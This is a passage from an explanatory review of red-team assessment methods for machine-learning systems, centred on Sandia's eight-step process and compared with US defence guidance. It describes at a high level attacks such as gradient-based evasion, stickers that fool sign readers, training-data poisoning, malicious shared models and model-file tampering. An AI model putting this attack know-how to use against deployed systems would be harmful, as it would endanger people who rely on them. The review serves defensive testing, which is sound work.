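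None of the NIST dimensions directly measures money, time or staff. Sandia's older Generic Threat Matrix covers time and staff, but not ML knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that threat models should include costs, since attackers avoid attacks that are too expensive. They also criticise measuring cost only by the number of queries. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past ML detectors, the winning team used only 320 queries but was the last of the top four teams to submit its solutions. Its attack may have taken a lot of human time, which a query count would not include.

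Surveys can help show how much access real attackers have. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They asked who could reach the training data, the model and its outputs, and compared the answers with what researchers assume in six well-studied kinds of attack. The assumptions behind all six matched some real systems. But researchers often assumed too much access, especially in how much training data attackers could change and how many queries they could make.

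The researchers recruited respondents through personal contacts, social media and online communities, so the sample isn't random. Limited access may also be enough for an attacker. Grosse and colleagues point out that some attacks need few resources, and Souly and colleagues later found that the number of malicious documents needed to poison a language model hardly grew with the size of its training data. The survey is therefore a weak reason to leave poisoning out of the threat model, though it does support asking a system's owner how much of the training data can be changed, and by whom.

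### Breaking in or fooling the model

Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity catalogues. Smith and Ingram, two of the researchers behind the 2023 process, later covered this area in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025). They argue that cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, assuming the attacker has cyber access.

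The mathematical attacks in question mostly use gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input, such as each pixel, would affect the model's error. The attacker can then make many tiny changes that together produce a wrong answer. This normally requires detailed knowledge of the model or a way to estimate the gradient through queries. An attack on a camera also has to work at different distances and in different light. An intruder already inside the system may not need any of this. In the 2023 paper's examples, the intruder could replace the saved model or change the threshold at which the system acts.

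Smith and Ingram cite Apruzzese and colleagues in support, and the case studies in that work suggest that real attackers seldom use mathematical methods. In one case, attackers got past a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, with simple tricks that people have known for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence that anybody had used gradients, although they admit that such use would be extremely hard to prove. Another case is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The upper layers, not all of which use ML, can block most attacks before they reach the deep-learning model at the bottom.

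This evidence supports only half of Smith and Ingram's argument. The people who made the phishing pages avoided the mathematics, but they did so by changing their own pages and didn't need to break into the detector. A simple attack from outside is a third option, and for some systems it may be the most likely one. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders can't see the gradients of a network intrusion detection model and usually can't query it, so the most practical attacks are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

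There are exceptions. Anyone can study a model whose developer has published its parameters. Even when the model is secret, an attacker can compute an attack on a substitute model and try it on the real one. Grosse and colleagues include this technique among the known forms of evasion. A team shouldn't rule out gradient-based attacks just because the owner keeps the model private.

Smith and Ingram's assumption that the attacker has cyber access also matters a lot, because breaking into a car's computer may be much harder than putting a sticker on a sign. If the team running the accompanying cyber assessment gets in easily, the ML assessors have good reason to concentrate on model files and settings. Otherwise, they should spend more time on attacks through the camera.

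Smith and Ingram also argue that AI changes what intruders want. Attackers have traditionally tried to gain access to a network, raise their privileges, move from machine to machine and steal data. With an AI system, they may instead try to change its outputs. They could slow the system down, flood its users with false alarms or make it less accurate. A cyber team that looks mainly for data theft could overlook an intruder who changes one setting and leaves, which is one reason to ask about the attacker's goal in step 1.

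The incidents that Smith and Ingram describe are better evidence that attackers have new ways into systems than that they have new goals. In early 2024, more than 100 malicious models turned up on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They exploited a flaw to run an attacker's code when somebody loaded them. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular ML toolkit, and it collected usernames and files from the computers of people who installed it. Both attacks took advantage of how ML developers work, but running code and stealing data are familiar aims. Smith and Ingram rely more on academic studies when they discuss tampering with a model's decisions. They state in their abstract that attackers "are shifting their objectives", but the body of the paper is mostly about what attackers can or may do.

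### Who belongs on the team

Step 2 creates what Smith and colleagues call the Integrated Assessment Team, which plans and carries out the assessment. The team must include experts in ML and in adversarial ML who understand the system, its ML component and the field where it is used. An ML expert can judge whether the training data fit the task and whether the developers measured the right thing. An adversarial-ML expert knows how to attack a model and coordinates the details of the attacks. Domain and mission experts advise on those details because they know which failures would do the most harm.

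In the slides, Smith gives a longer list of possible additional team members: an independent adversarial-ML expert, an independent ML expert, a domain expert, the ML developer and a stakeholder. The word "additional" suggests that he is adding people to an existing cyber red team, which would explain why the list includes no cyber specialists even though a third of the assessment is about cyber weaknesses. Neither the slides nor the paper specifies a team size.

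Others have also called for mixed teams. *AI Integrity* argues that a successful attack on an AI company's models typically has two phases, first breaking into the infrastructure and then exploiting the development process. Traditional cyber red teams are good at the first phase but usually lack expertise in attacking ML, while ML security specialists may lack the skills of a state's hackers. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recommend multifunctional teams because they think AI red teams focus too much on flaws in individual models and overlook problems that arise from interactions between models, users and their surroundings.

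Specialists from different fields may need time to understand each other. A cyber specialist would probably call model theft a breach of confidentiality, but Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial ML researchers tend to call it a privacy attack. A stakeholder who hears "privacy" might think only of personal data and rate the risk incorrectly.

The journal version of the paper adds a requirement missing from the preprint, which is that the red team should be independent of both the mission team and the development team. Smith and colleagues want to protect assessors from pressures such as career retribution or damaged relationships with the developers. For example, a developer who finds a serious flaw in a colleague's model may have to delay the project and then keep working with that colleague.

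Robbins and colleagues had given different reasons in 2007, including that developers tend to find only the problems they already have in mind. The difference affects who counts as independent. An engineer from another project might notice problems the developers hadn't considered, but if both projects have the same manager, the engineer's career could still suffer.

The slides are hard to reconcile with this requirement. Smith calls the ML and adversarial-ML experts "independent" but also lists the developer as a possible member, and a stakeholder could easily belong to the mission team. Both could still be useful, since the developer may remember decisions that nobody wrote down and the stakeholder knows what the system has to achieve. IDART teams usually included customer representatives too.

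But the team can get most of this help without making either person a member. In the journal version, the assessors interview developers during step 3, and Smith and colleagues rate access to the developer as useful but not essential. The stakeholder fills in ratings in step 1 and meets the team again for the impact analysis. Making them members would add fairly little information, and it would let the developer help judge their own work. The journal's rule is therefore safer, at least for the people who decide how serious a finding is and whether to report it.

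A stakeholder who wants the system in use quickly may also have a reason to rate concerns too low. The later worksheets in the slides offer some protection because they have a separate column where the ML and adversarial-ML experts rate the risks they have identified. If the stakeholder rates a concern low and the experts rate the related risk high, the disagreement is at least recorded.

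## Sandia's 2023 extension: from gathering documents to testing

After the owner and the assessment team settle the terms, the technical work starts with step 3 of the Sandia process, in which the team reads about what the application is for, how the system works and what its ML component does. Smith notes in his slides that the team does this "BEFORE touching the system". Reading can't disrupt the system, and it helps the team decide which tests are worth running later.

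Documents are the team's main source and, according to Smith, generally the only material it receives. Smith and colleagues would also like the team to interview developers, who can explain what the documents leave out. The team also searches public sources, particularly for information about the ML component and known ways to subvert it. For example, if a company built its sign reader on a freely available model, researchers may already have published attacks on that model.

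Some owners can provide little else, because a government that buys a system from a contractor may not get rights to the training data. According to *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), published in the same journal as the Sandia paper, many of the methods researchers have developed for testing ML models are inadequate for US defence programmes, because one organisation develops the system and another has to test it.

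### Features and labels

Smith and colleagues tell the team to look closely at the data during this step, especially the choice of features and the quality of labels. A feature is a piece of information that the model uses, such as the shape of a sign or the colour of its border. Smith and colleagues want the team to know how the developers chose the features because those choices show "what is considered important to the system and what is thrown away".

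Suppose the developers of a sign reader converted every picture to greyscale to save computing time. The model would do poorly on signs that differ mainly in colour. If the test pictures included few such signs, its score would barely drop, but the team could predict this failure from one line of documentation about the conversion.

Wrong labels in the training data teach the model wrong answers, and those in the evaluation data distort its score. If 5 percent of the evaluation labels are wrong, a model that reads every sign correctly will score only 95 percent.

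Labels can also be accurate but leave out something important. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) has separate checks for whether labels are correct and whether they cover everything that matters to the mission. For example, the labels in a set of road pictures might give the right number for every speed-limit sign but not whether the sign applies to the main road or to an exit. A car trained on those pictures could read a sign correctly and still slow down in the wrong place.

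The guidebook also covers how developers prepare data between collection and training, such as by removing unusual values or estimating missing ones. Both can be reasonable, but the unusual values may be rare real cases, and a dataset with many estimated values may no longer resemble the conditions of use. The department recommends data cards, short documents that record where the data came from, when and why it was collected, how developers changed it and what its known limits are. Smith and colleagues recommend a similar format called datasheets. An assessment team that receives only documents would learn more from a good data card than from most other pages.

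At this point, the team's ML and adversarial-ML experts start their own risk worksheet. Smith's template has rows for adversarial, privacy and cyber risks but not for ordinary performance problems such as poor labels, so the team has to add rows for these.

### Finding the component and its surroundings

In step 4, discovery and scanning, the team turns from the documents to the system itself. Smith divides the work into three questions:

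- System recon: what infrastructure surrounds the ML component?
- ML detect: is there actually an ML component, and where is it?
- ML recon: where are the data pipeline, the configuration files and the other places where someone could affect the component?

The infrastructure includes the computers, storage and software that feed the model and pass on its results. Sandia National Laboratories advises its cyber assessors to look for differences between how a system was defined, how developers implemented it and how operators configured it. The documents from step 3 mostly describe how it was defined. For example, the model confidence required for a car to act on a sign might be 90 percent in the manual but 60 percent in the installed settings.

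The team asks whether the system has an ML component at all because, as Smith and colleagues explain, the owner may not have fully disclosed it. In that case, the team has to find it. The software libraries that a system loads are one clue, since some exist mainly to build and run ML models. A product sold as "AI" may also turn out to follow rules that people wrote by hand. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense calls this kind of AI "just software" and considers standard software testing sufficient for it. A team that finds only such rules can drop most of the remaining ML work.

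For the last question, the team follows the data through the system. In a car's road-sign reader, the team might list the camera, the pictures stored for future training, the settings file and the link that carries results to the dashboard. Smith and colleagues treat every such data flow as an interface the team can test for weaknesses and for its effect on the model's output. They also recommend understanding the data's chain of custody, meaning who or what holds it at each stage.

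The team may find the model but have no way to send it inputs directly, so it has to show signs to the camera and watch the dashboard. When the dashboard is wrong, the team can't easily tell whether the camera, the processing or the model caused the error. The Department of Defense advises testers in this position to design tests of the whole system around the ways ML models tend to fail, such as large changes in output after small changes in input.

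Scanning is routine in cyber red teaming, but AI red teams do not report it in the literature that *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) draws on.

### Three assessments at once

Step 5 has three parts, which cover the infrastructure that supports the model, adversarial attacks on the model, and the model's performance when nobody is attacking it. In each part, the team identifies problems and plans how to exploit or test them.

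For the infrastructure, the team examines the data stores, processing software and configuration files it found in step 4. It checks the libraries and their dependencies for known vulnerabilities. It also considers changes an intruder could make without exploiting a flaw in the code, such as replacing the saved model, altering a setting or tampering with data on its way to the model. Many systems have a model file that an intruder could replace because they reload a saved model instead of training a new one each time.

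One setting that Smith and colleagues mention determines when a system retrains. An intruder who changed it might cause no visible error at first. The model would gradually become outdated, and its owner might mistake the slow decline in performance for ordinary drift.

For the adversarial part, the team considers evasion, poisoning, stealing and misuse in light of the threat model, and examines any defences. Smith and colleagues report that proposed defences have had limited success, so the team has good reason to test a defence before giving the owner credit for it.

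Smith and colleagues describe adversarial attacks before performance in the preprint and after it in the journal version. They don't explain the change, but measuring performance first gives the team a baseline. Suppose a sign reader misses 3 percent of stop signs by day and 20 percent at night. If it misses 25 percent in a night-time test with stickers on the signs, the stickers account for only about five percentage points. A team that knew only the daytime figure would attribute 22 points to the stickers.

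### Measuring ordinary performance

The performance part has the most detailed instructions in the paper. Its purpose is to check that the model will work satisfactorily in use and to find out how it might behave with unfamiliar inputs. Smith and colleagues list six tasks, and ask the team to complete as many as its access and resources allow:

1. Inspect the data that the developers used for training and evaluation.
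2. Compare those data with data from the place where the system will operate.
3. Review the ML source code.
4. Train and evaluate the model independently, in an environment that represents the deployed system.
5. Review the methods that the developers used to understand the model's behaviour, such as explanations and estimates of uncertainty.
6. Document the findings, identify risks and recommend remedies.

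The fourth task, the most demanding, shows whether the developers' data and code produce a model as good as the one they delivered. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for testing AI-enabled military systems in realistic conditions, warns that training runs on the same data can produce different models. So the team would need to compare the delivered model with several retrained ones.

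If the delivered model behaves unlike all the retrained models, somebody may have made an unrecorded change to it or tampered with it. Close agreement is less informative, because if an attacker poisoned the training data, the retrained models will have learned from it too.

By the end, the team should be able to answer four questions. Does the component work as intended? Is it robust enough for the situations it will meet? Do people understand its limits and failure modes, and have they documented them? Did the developers follow best practice? A road-sign reader could work as intended but fail on the third question because nobody had documented that it can't read signs under snow. An owner who knew about that limit could warn drivers or turn the feature off in winter.

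Smith and colleagues organise the assessment along four axes: representative data, model performance, deployed performance and trust.

The team uses statistical tests to check whether the training data is representative, meaning that its features resemble those in the place of use. If 5 percent of the training pictures show roads at night but 40 percent of the driving happens at night, night-time roads are underrepresented. The team also considers whether there are enough examples and whether they cover the task.

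The score also depends on how developers split the data between training and evaluation. If they shuffled the frames of one video and put some in each set, the evaluation frames will be nearly identical to ones the model learned from, and the score will be too high. The score can also be too high if they trained the model on recent data and evaluated it on older data, since a model in use never has examples from the future.

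Smith and colleagues recommend independent data from the real environment, if available. The Department of Defense's manual is stricter. It requires an independent test set with no examples from the developers' data, and testers may not share the set with the developers. Developers who have seen the test pictures can tune a model to them, even unintentionally.

**Model performance.** The team checks that the type of model suits the task and the amount of data, and that the developers chose a sensible measure of success. Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, can be very misleading when the important cases are rare. If 100 of 10,000 road pictures contain a stop sign, a model that never reports one is 99 percent accurate but misses all 100.

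The Department of Defense's guidebook therefore also covers recall and precision. Recall is the share of real stop signs that the model finds, and precision is the share of its reported stop signs that are real:

- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)
- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

If the developers lower the threshold for reporting a sign, the model might find 95 of the 100 stop signs but also raise 190 false alarms. Its recall would be 95 percent and its precision 33 percent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the car responds to a reported sign, since a warning light on the dashboard is a much smaller nuisance than sudden braking. The guidebook's own example is a chemical weapons detector. If the contract rewards only successful detection, developers may build one with so many false alarms that soldiers can't use it.

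Smith and colleagues therefore ask the team to review how the developers set each threshold and how much the results depend on it. They also ask for separate scores for important or under-represented groups in the data. These scores would help to expose a model like the BadNets sign reader, whose weakness on speed-limit signs did not show in its average score. The team then checks that the model performs as well inside the full system as it does alone. Finally, the team checks that someone else could reproduce the results, which requires version control and records of the experiments.

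**Deployed performance.** This axis covers the risk that concept drift will make the model outdated.

**Trust.** A model can be very confident and wrong, so a good average score isn't enough reason for the team to trust an individual answer. Smith and colleagues look for explanations of the model's decisions, estimates of its uncertainty and defences against attacks. An expert might discover from an explanation that a sign reader was responding to the type of pole instead of the sign.

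Uncertainty estimates are useful partly because uncertainty has different sources. The model may approximate the task poorly, the camera may produce noisy pictures, or the car may encounter something absent from its training data, such as a foreign sign. A better camera would reduce only the noise. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that all of these methods are still open areas of research.

### Concept drift and the risk rubric

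The paper's example of concept drift, a system that recognises vehicles, gradually meets more vehicles unlike those in its training pictures. The appendix to the paper contains a rubric that rates each of the four axes as high, medium or low risk. For the vehicle system, the ratings for deployed performance would work roughly like this:

- High risk: nobody has acknowledged that vehicles will change. The owner has listed no risks, doesn't monitor incoming pictures and has no process for retraining the model.
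- Medium risk: the owner has documented the danger from new vehicles, but either nobody monitors the pictures or there is no process for adapting the model.
- Low risk: the owner understands the danger, compares incoming pictures with the assumptions behind the training and has a way to update the model.

These ratings describe how well the owner has prepared rather than how far performance has already fallen. A vehicle recogniser in a country with few new cars could get a high-risk rating and still work well for years. Smith and colleagues separately ask the team to quantify the effect of an outdated model, which the team could do by testing it on pictures from successive years.

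Monitoring also has limits. The Department of Defense explains in its guidebook that drift detection usually compares recent inputs with the original data, and that a system may need extra instruments for this. This comparison could reveal unfamiliar vehicle body shapes, but it might miss a change in the correct answer. If the authorities moved a type of van from one vehicle class to another, the pictures would look the same as before, and only new labels would show that the model's answers were now wrong.

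The department also lists adversaries' reactions as a cause of drift. If smugglers noticed that a checkpoint's system recognised some vehicles poorly and switched to those, they would worsen its performance without altering an input or the training data. This kind of drift falls between the adversarial and performance parts of the Sandia assessment, so someone on the team has to be responsible for it.

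In the rubric's row for data, failure to provide the data is itself a reason for a high-risk rating, so an owner can't improve the rating by withholding a bad dataset. In the row for trust, low risk requires explanations that an expert has verified, defences against attacks and a measure of uncertainty. Any one of these may be enough for medium risk, provided that the aspects most related to "MA" (an abbreviation Smith and colleagues don't spell out) are satisfactory. A model with no defences could therefore receive a medium rating for trust, so an owner worried about attacks should read the reasons behind the rating. The paper has no rule for combining the four ratings into one.

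### Running the tests and following their effects

In step 6, the team carries out the planned attacks and tests the model's performance, reliability and robustness. Smith and colleagues describe this step in two sentences, partly because the team has already done much of the performance work, such as retraining the model, in step 5.

The team records what happens to the model and to the parts of the system that depend on it. For a sign reader, that means following a wrong answer to the dashboard, the speed controller and finally the car's behaviour on the road. The mistake might be corrected, for instance if the car compares the sign with a map and uses the map's speed limit. It might also get worse if the car stores the wrong limit and keeps using it for several kilometres.

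Some systems include a safeguard for this purpose called runtime assurance, which the Department of Defense describes in its guidebook. A monitor continually selects either the ML model or a simpler, more dependable alternative, so even a successful attack on the model may do no harm. But the team also has to test whether the monitor detects the problem, whether the switch happens in time and whether the alternative is good enough. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual from the same department under its new name, the Department of War, likewise requires testers to evaluate effects that cascade through both the physical and the digital world.

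Smith also advises the team to record what it did not evaluate, since a reader could mistake a gap for a good result. The team should describe effects in language the customer knows, with help from the domain expert. "The car drove through three of 20 stop signs" will mean more to most owners than "recall was 0.85".

### What a copy can replace

Attacking a system in use could harm the people who depend on it, so the team may need to attack a copy instead. Smith and colleagues prefer the actual data and deployment environment where possible but accept substitutes. A container can stand in for the production system because it closely reproduces much of the software. The team can also discard it after a test and start from a clean one, which makes it easier to repeat an experiment or compare two attacks fairly.

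Containers would suit many of the attacks in step 6 as well as the performance tests. The fourth performance task allows the retraining environment to differ from the deployed one. In the preprint, it should be "ideally, identical to" the deployed environment, while in the journal version it has to represent the deployed system, ideally with high fidelity.

A container does not include the camera, the weather or the car's own processor. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that testing anything other than the actual software on the intended operating system and processors may miss important failures. Timing errors can also make a simulation misleading. If pictures reach the model faster in the copy than in the car, the copy may recognise a sign that the car would pass before recognising it. Developers sometimes compress a model to fit it onto a small device, and a team that tests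 only the full-size model might miss errors that compression introduced. The department's 2024 manual requires testers to consider the effects of compression.

Copies are also less useful for finding mistakes in how operators run a system. A fresh container would have the settings the team gave it, so the team would miss a password file that an operator had left open on the real machine. Sandia's separate method for working networks is meant to find vulnerabilities in configurations and workflows.

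The two kinds of test can complement each other. The Defense Science Board, an advisory committee that the Department of Defense quotes in its guidebook, recommends exploring thousands of cases in simulation, then checking in the real world that the system behaves the same way in extreme cases. For a sign reader, the team could try many signs and lighting conditions on the copy and take only the most worrying ones to a closed test track.

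### Performance testing inside a red team

Because Sandia includes performance tests, one team can investigate problems whose cause is unclear at first. For example, a group of stop signs in a dataset may be mislabeled because of a careless worker or an attacker. The Department of Defense's checklist for training data includes both correct labels and freedom from poisoning. A tester checking only accuracy might correct the labels without asking how they became wrong, and a red team attacking only the finished model might never open the dataset.

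Performance tests can also reveal possible attacks. Smith and colleagues note that attackers can exploit a model's tendency to be confidently wrong. If the team finds that a sign reader gives confident answers to pictures of shop signs, that fault could affect any driver, and it also gives the adversarial-ML expert a promising place to look for attacks.

Testing performance makes the assessment a much larger job. The team may need only one success to prove that an attack is possible, but it needs many representative examples to estimate how often a model fails. If an owner wants 95 percent confidence that a sign reader misreads fewer than one sign in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 independent test signs, the correct answer for each, and no errors in the results. With the code review and retraining included, the performance part could easily take longer than the attacks.

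It also changes the kind of judgement the team makes. Checking for version control and proper documentation is close to compliance testing, which Smith otherwise distinguishes from a red team's work. These checks are useful, but they don't require people who can think like an adversary. An owner with a limited budget could ask ordinary testers to do them first and give the results to the red team.

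The US military mostly separates cyber testing from other testing of AI systems. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook for developmental testers, who examine systems still in development, leaves AI-specific cyber risks to a separate cyber guidebook. CSIAC (2025), the department's cybersecurity information centre, lists an online appendix on AI-enabled systems for that guidebook. The Department of War gives cyber testing its own planning process and requires teams that are independent of the developers. The separation isn't complete, because the 2024 manual calls for testers to track a model's performance "including in the presence of adversarial attacks". That manual doesn't cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

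Separate teams each have a more manageable task, but they have to exchange information that the Sandia team would already share. A cyber tester may report, as a minor problem, that any user can edit a settings file. An ML tester may know that one number in that file determines whether the car reacts to stop signs, but not that any user can change it.

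## Sandia's 2023 extension: impact, report and what could not be tested

By the end of step 6, the team has a list of faults in the ML component and a record of how they affect the rest of the system. In step 7, the impact analysis, Smith and colleagues ask the team to combine the results of the attacks and the performance tests, and to judge both by what they mean for the application. For example, a carmaker can't decide whether a car with a sign reader is safe to sell from an error rate alone.

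### From a fault to its consequences

In steps 3, 5 and 6, the experts' worksheet has three columns, for the risk, its consequences and the experts' rating. For step 7, Smith expands it to six. He gives only the headings, so the entries here are an illustration for a car's sign reader:

| Column | Example entry |
|---|---|
| ML risk | Someone puts a sticker on a stop sign |
| Consequence to the ML component | The model reads the sign as a speed limit |
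| Experts' rating | High, because the sticker is cheap and few people would notice it |
| System risk | The speed controller receives a speed limit instead of a signal to stop |
| Impact on the system | The car doesn't brake |
| Impact on the application | The car may hit crossing traffic, so it can't carry passengers safely |

The separate columns are useful because a serious fault in the model may do little harm to the system. If the model misreads every parking sign but the car ignores parking signs, the team will write almost nothing in the last two columns. A leak of training pictures wouldn't affect the car's driving either, but it could still matter for the application. If the pictures show faces and number plates, the car's maker may have broken a promise to keep them private.

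In the slides, Smith lists some points for the experts to consider when they rate a risk. For an adversarial attack, they are its ease, stealth, feasibility and "analytic impact", which presumably means its effect on the model's results. For cyber risks, they include readable configuration files and unsecured data stores. He doesn't explain how to weigh these points against each other, so the experts have to decide whether an easy but conspicuous attack is worse than a difficult one that nobody would notice.

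The team also proposes remedies. The owner can interrupt the chain in the worksheet at several places. The developers could retrain the model on pictures of signs with stickers, or they could make the car compare each sign with a map before it acts. Since defences inside models have had limited success, a change elsewhere in the car may work better. But the map might not include a new junction, so the team has to examine the remedy as well as the fault.

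### Matching the experts' findings to the stakeholder's concerns

The team then meets the stakeholder and compares its worksheet with the concerns the stakeholder rated in step 1. Smith wants the team to connect each ML risk to one of those concerns. The sticker attack belongs with a concern about missed stop signs. Other findings may match none of the step 1 concerns, such as a finding that an intruder could make the car brake for signs that don't exist. The team and the stakeholder then have to decide how important the new concern is.

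A concern from step 1 may also have no matching finding, a case Smith doesn't discuss. The team may have tried to steal the model and failed, or it may never have tried because the rules of engagement didn't allow it. The stakeholder can take some comfort from the missing finding only if the team tried the attack.

If the analysis exposes a gap, the team can repeat any earlier step. Suppose the stakeholder mentions at the meeting that the company will also sell the car in Quebec, where many stop signs read "Arrêt". The team would go back to step 5 and check whether the training pictures include such signs. If it needed an expert on Canadian roads, it would go back to step 2. If it suspected poisoning but the training data was out of scope, it would have to go back to step 1 and agree with the owner on new rules of engagement.

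Smith and colleagues set no limit on these repetitions, so the owner and the team have to decide when the remaining gaps are small enough to leave for the report.

### Severity without a scale

The stated objective of step 7 is to "quantify the severity" of each vulnerability or unexpected behaviour, but Smith and colleagues give no unit, numerical scale or formula for doing so. Smith's worksheets have no rating scale either, and the paper's rubric covers only performance.

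Ordinary failures are easier to quantify than attacks. Suppose a car passes ten stop signs a day, snow covers the signs on five days a year, and the model misses 20 percent of snow-covered signs. The owner can expect each car to miss about ten signs a year. The same calculation doesn't work for the sticker attack. The team can measure how often an attempt succeeds, but the number of attempts depends on what attackers decide. Ranking snow and stickers on the same list therefore depends partly on judgement.

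Such a ranking can still help an owner decide what to fix first. But without a common scale, the owner would struggle to compare systems that different teams assessed, or to tell whether a system had become safer since its last assessment.

### A report that others can repeat

In step 8, the team writes its final report. Smith and colleagues expect it to cover:

- cyber vulnerabilities that would affect the ML component's performance
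- the component's expected performance, and how uncertain that estimate is
- its vulnerabilities to adversarial attacks
- data that could leak through it
- the impact of these problems on the system and the application
- ways to reduce the vulnerabilities and improve performance.

The report also summarises the steps behind each conclusion in enough detail for others to reproduce the attacks and the performance assessment. The developers can then confirm that a fault is real and, after repairing it, rerun the attack to see whether it still works.

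A description of the attack is not enough to reproduce an ML result, because two versions of a model may respond differently to the same sticker and training usually involves random choices. The team would also need to record the model, data and settings it used, as well as the random seed, a number that lets a program make the same "random" choices again. Smith and colleagues tell assessors to check that the developers keep the same kind of records.

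A report this detailed could also help an attacker. Neither version of the paper sets rules for who may read it.

The report must also name anything the team could not assess for lack of a resource and explain the resulting risk. For example, if the team did not receive the training data, the report should say so and add that the team could not check for poisoning, so the sign reader may contain a hidden response to a sticker. A high accuracy score wouldn't remove this risk, as the BadNets experiment showed. The owner can then decide whether to accept the risk or release the data.

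### What the team needs from the owner

To show which resources the team needs, Smith and colleagues rate 14 of them for each of the three parts of the assessment. They use four levels:

- **Low:** the resource is optional.
- **Medium:** it would be useful, but the team can do the work successfully without it.
- **High:** the team needs it but can find another way, usually at extra cost.
- **Critical:** the team can't complete that part satisfactorily without it.

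Sandia's 2023 extension gives the source code that processes the data as an example of a high rating. The team may need this code to assess performance, but can manage without it if they have the training and evaluation data.

| Resource | Supporting infrastructure | ML performance | Adversarial ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From development** | | | |
| Documentation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| ML developer | Medium | Medium | Medium |
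| Data source code | Medium | High | High |
| Training data | Low | Critical | Critical |
| Evaluation data | Low | Critical | Critical |
| ML source code | Medium | Critical | High |
| Trained model | Medium | High | Critical |
| **From deployment** | | | |
| System inputs | High | Medium | Medium |
| Data processing | High | High | Medium |
| Data storage | High | High | High |
| Other system components | Critical | Low | Low |
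| Operational environment | Critical | Low | Low |
| Deployed ML component | Critical | High | High |
| End users | Low | Medium | Medium |

Smith and colleagues also give each resource an overall rating, which is always the highest of the three ratings shown here. A resource that is critical to one part is therefore critical to the whole assessment. Half of the 14 resources are rated critical overall.

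Training data has a low rating for the infrastructure part because the team can check software libraries, data stores and settings files without opening the training pictures. The rating is critical for the performance part because, without the pictures, the team can't tell whether they represent the roads where the car will drive, and it can't retrain the model to check the developers' results. The rating is also critical for the adversarial part, where the team would want to look for poisoned examples. If the owner withholds the training data, the team can't get a satisfactory result for two of the three parts, whatever else it receives.

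Many owners may be in this position, since a team typically receives only the documentation and the deployed system. The deployed system may well include everything critical to the infrastructure part, but neither it nor the documentation includes the training or evaluation data. Interviews with the developer wouldn't make up for the missing data, because the paper rates the developer's help as only of medium importance. By these ratings, a team with the usual materials can complete just one part of the assessment satisfactorily.

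A team without the critical resources can still find some problems. With only a car and a printer, it might show that a sticker makes the sign reader miss a stop sign, which would be a real vulnerability even if the team had never seen the training data. The missing data matters most when the team finds nothing. If 20 stickers failed, the team couldn't conclude that the model was safe, because a poisoned model might respond only to a sticker the team hadn't tried.

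The ratings don't always fit the rest of the method. Smith and colleagues let the team use substitute datasets when necessary, but don't say whether a substitute is good enough where the real data is critical. For performance, they give the operational environment a low rating and system inputs a medium one. Yet one of the performance tasks is to compare the training data with data from the place of use, which would be hard for a team without pictures from real roads.

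An owner could get the most from the table before buying or building a system, when a contract can still be written to include access to the data. The Department of Defense recommends in its 2025 guidebook that testers join a project early, partly because developers keep refining an ML model and each change needs evaluation. Testers who join at the start could also ask for the training data while the developers are still collecting it.

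### A method without a published trial

Smith and colleagues offer what they call "considerations". They don't report any assessment that used the eight steps, and neither does Smith in his slides. Most of their attack examples come from other researchers' experiments. They based the performance rubric on existing literature, including guidelines for AI in healthcare and a US Navy document on rigour in AI development.

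It is therefore unclear how long an assessment takes, how many people it needs and how much it costs. There is also no evidence on whether two teams would rate the same fault similarly, or whether one team that does all three parts finds problems that separate teams would miss.

Sandia may have relevant experience that it hasn't made public. According to his biography in the journal, Smith's applied research includes assessing systems with an ML component. The paper's official record lists the US Department of Defense as its sponsor, and weaknesses in military systems are often secret. Unpublished experience could have improved the method, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

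The older method, IDART, has a longer record. Sandia National Laboratories reports that its assessors use IDART regularly and update it frequently, and that it is designed to be repeatable and produce measurable results. This record supports the steps the two methods share, such as studying the system and starting from the owner's worst fears, but provides much less support for the new work on model performance and adversarial ML.

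*A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) appeared three months after the Sandia paper. Its method, RED-AI, has five stages and a checklist, and it also leaves a full conventional security evaluation to others. The researchers consulted AI owners and cyber security leaders, revised the method during real-world testing and published highlights from one example. Because they chose the example themselves, it is weak evidence that RED-AI works better than other methods, but it does let readers see what the steps produce in practice, which the Sandia paper doesn't.

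The clearest sign that the 2023 method was later used comes from two of its original researchers, Smith and Ingram. In their 2025 survey, they write that the test and evaluation community "is instantiating" the method, which suggests that people were putting it into practice, but they don't name an organisation, a system or a completed assessment. They describe the same three parts as in 2023 and announce no revision.

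Smith and Ingram also observe that most red-teaming frameworks for AI concentrate on the model, and that researchers are only beginning to explore how to assess the whole process of development and deployment. Besides their own method, they mention Mauri and Damiani (2022), who adapted STRIDE, Microsoft's threat-modelling scheme of six types of security threat, to the life cycle of AI systems. STRIDE can help a team list possible threats, but the team would still need a way to test them.

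The official guidance of the Department of Defense, which paid for the paper, shows little sign of the method. The department's 2025 guidebook covers many of the same topics, including data quality, drift and early access for testers, but its reference list doesn't include the Sandia paper. Military teams could still be using the method without citing it.

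## Japan's government guide and its worked example

The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, published a red-team method in September 2024 and later released records of a trial, which the Sandia researchers had not done. The trial is the main addition in version 1.10 of the institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025). That version was still the latest on the guide's web page in August 2026, and the institute promises further revisions there.

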